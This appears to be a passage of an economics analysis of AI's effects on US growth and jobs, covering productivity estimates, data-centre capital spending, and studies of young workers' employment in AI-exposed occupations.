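- **Hidden work:** Anthropic measures the real saving. Nobody can observe how long the same task would have taken the same person without AI, and people may check or rewrite Claude's answer after the conversation ends. If they lost a third of the time saved this way, the gain would be about 1.1 points.
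- **Use of the time saved:** people spend it on equally valuable work. Bottleneck tasks could prevent this.
- **Investment:** firms buy enough equipment to keep up with their more productive workers. With labour receiving 60 percent of income, a gain of 1.8 points in labour productivity requires about 1.1 points of TFP growth, and extra capital provides the rest.

Anthropic's users probably choose tasks that suit Claude, so other people may save less time on the same kind of work, and the estimate may be too high for today's models. But it assumes that AI never improves, so it could still be too low for the next ten years.

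Zhao summarises Furman's reply as warning that weak links could prevent an explosion in output. But even an extra 1.8 percentage points of annual growth would force governments and central banks to rethink their forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office expects long-run growth of 1.7 percent a year, so the gain would roughly double that rate and return growth to its late-1990s pace.

The estimate therefore gives limited support to both the East Coast and West Coast views. It is about 15 times as large as Acemoglu's 2024 forecast when both are expressed as labour productivity, but it is far below explosive growth and describes a one-time rise in the level of output. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that Furman closed the discussion by saying he hoped McCrory would return to explain which of McCrory's forecasts were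 wrong, and that his own were wrong too.

### The boost from building data centres

AI's clearest effect on GDP so far comes from spending on the data centres that run it. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The last two rows are forecasts from May 2026.

| Year | Capital spending by the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
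|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

They cite an estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon that this spending accounted for about a fifth of American economic growth in the last quarter of 2025. The effect on growth depends on how much spending rises, not on its level. Spending is forecast to rise by $374 billion in 2026, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. If half of that went on imported chips and other foreign goods, which don't count towards American GDP, the rest would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth. If spending then stayed at $755 billion in 2027, it would add nothing to growth that year.

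Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the centre later stands empty. More computers per worker can also raise labour productivity without raising TFP, which may partly explain the pattern Furman described.

The spending does show what managers expect. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive the AI sector would have to become to justify about $2.5 trillion of investment between 2024 and 2027. They assume that the sector's capital was worth $620 billion before the boom and that a quarter of it wears out each year. On these assumptions, the sector's productivity has to rise about 2.7-fold; otherwise, companies are making the largest misallocation of capital in history.

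Managers who spend this much probably believe their forecasts, but they could still be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter themselves write that the boom is "not yet in productivity data". Warsh warned at the November conference that disappointing returns could lower share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

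An investment boom fits the West Coast view best, since people who expect fast automation have reason to build for it. A boom is also consistent with the East Coast view, because investors have often spent heavily on new technologies long before those technologies raised productivity.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest sign that AI may be affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do, then compared how employment in them had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

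| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |

Young workers in exposed occupations are therefore 19 percent behind those in less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and pay hardly changed.

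A gap of 19 percent can partly reflect young people moving into other occupations, so it does not mean that AI has destroyed 19 percent of these jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead, the numbers change to 90 and 110, an 18 percent gap, even though everyone has a job. Such moves cannot explain everything in the ADP data, because young workers' total employment fell slightly while every older group's grew.

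Furman gives a plausible reason why AI might affect junior staff most. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he writes that AI could do 95 percent of his work as a junior White House economist in the 1990s, which was mostly analysis and drafting. He says it could not do his later job running the Council of Economic Advisers, which was mostly meetings, speeches and briefing the president. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly find that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely on knowledge that has been written down, while experienced workers did well where knowledge comes from practice.

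### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which might explain why young programmers struggled. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The fall is also largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks and not just to help with them, a pattern that is harder to attribute to interest rates.

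Some evidence suggests that AI may not be the cause. Trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a separate study of job advertisements that also found a larger fall in exposed occupations, but that fall began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year.

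The gap also shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take education into account. The data cannot show whether graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI or whether AI is replacing them because it can supply much of the knowledge they gained at university. The gap is smaller in national surveys too, and ADP's sample includes few very small firms. Smith's (2026) summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers calculate them.

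AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much. The West Coast view came closer to predicting it, because Amodei and others warned specifically about entry-level office jobs. But a fall of 11 percent in three and a half years is still far from the loss of half of those jobs.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer people?

Comparing firms avoids having to guess which occupations AI affects, but two large studies reach opposite results. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reports on the Ramp and Revelio study, which followed 21,599 American firms. He reports that employment grew by 10.2 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, and that heavy users accounted for all of the gain. Their entry-level employment rose by 12 percent.

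In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched a Danish survey of firms with monthly payroll records to study firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, these firms had fallen 11 percent further behind their own earlier trends than firms that had not adopted AI. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired fewer people, especially in occupations exposed to AI.

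The American firms that adopted AI were already larger, growing faster and more likely to have venture capital. A start-up that has just raised $50 million may hire staff and buy AI in the same month, without either causing the other. The Danish comparison accounts better for steady differences in growth between firms, but a firm that expects a bad year might adopt AI to avoid hiring. Neither result shows what happens to total employment, since a firm that grows because of AI may take customers from competitors, who then need fewer staff.

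The Danish study also found that employment fell in AI-exposed industries, but that adoption of AI accounted for only about a quarter of the fall. The gap in the American payroll data may likewise have causes other than AI.

### The job market as a whole

American unemployment was 4.1 percent when Furman and McCrory spoke, which is low by the standards of the past half-century. Young workers could still be suffering real harm. If young workers in occupations exposed to AI made up 3 percent of the workforce, an 11 percent fall in their employment would raise the unemployment rate by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

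Even so, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, when many were looking for their first job. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. Graduates who cannot find work in exposed occupations may be taking other jobs, and government surveys may be too small to detect a modest rise in unemployment.

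AI might also affect pay before employment. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, studied 321 occupations and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in those where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. In the ADP and Danish data, by contrast, employment changed and pay did not. Averages for whole occupations could hide a fall in hiring of young people, but they would not explain why only this study found an effect on wages.

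In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The 3 percent represents fewer than 40 people, and such a survey cannot count jobs that employers never advertised. Employers' explanations for layoffs are no more reliable. They attributed 87,714 announced job cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, Ellison reports, but a company may prefer blaming AI to admitting that it hired too many people.

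The job figures count against the most confident West Coast forecasts. Furman told the Harvard audience that, a few years earlier, experts at a leading AI laboratory had shown him what they expected AI to be able to do by 2026 and had told him that many jobs would be gone by now. He doubted both forecasts. AI has since surpassed the predictions about its abilities, but the predicted job losses have not happened.
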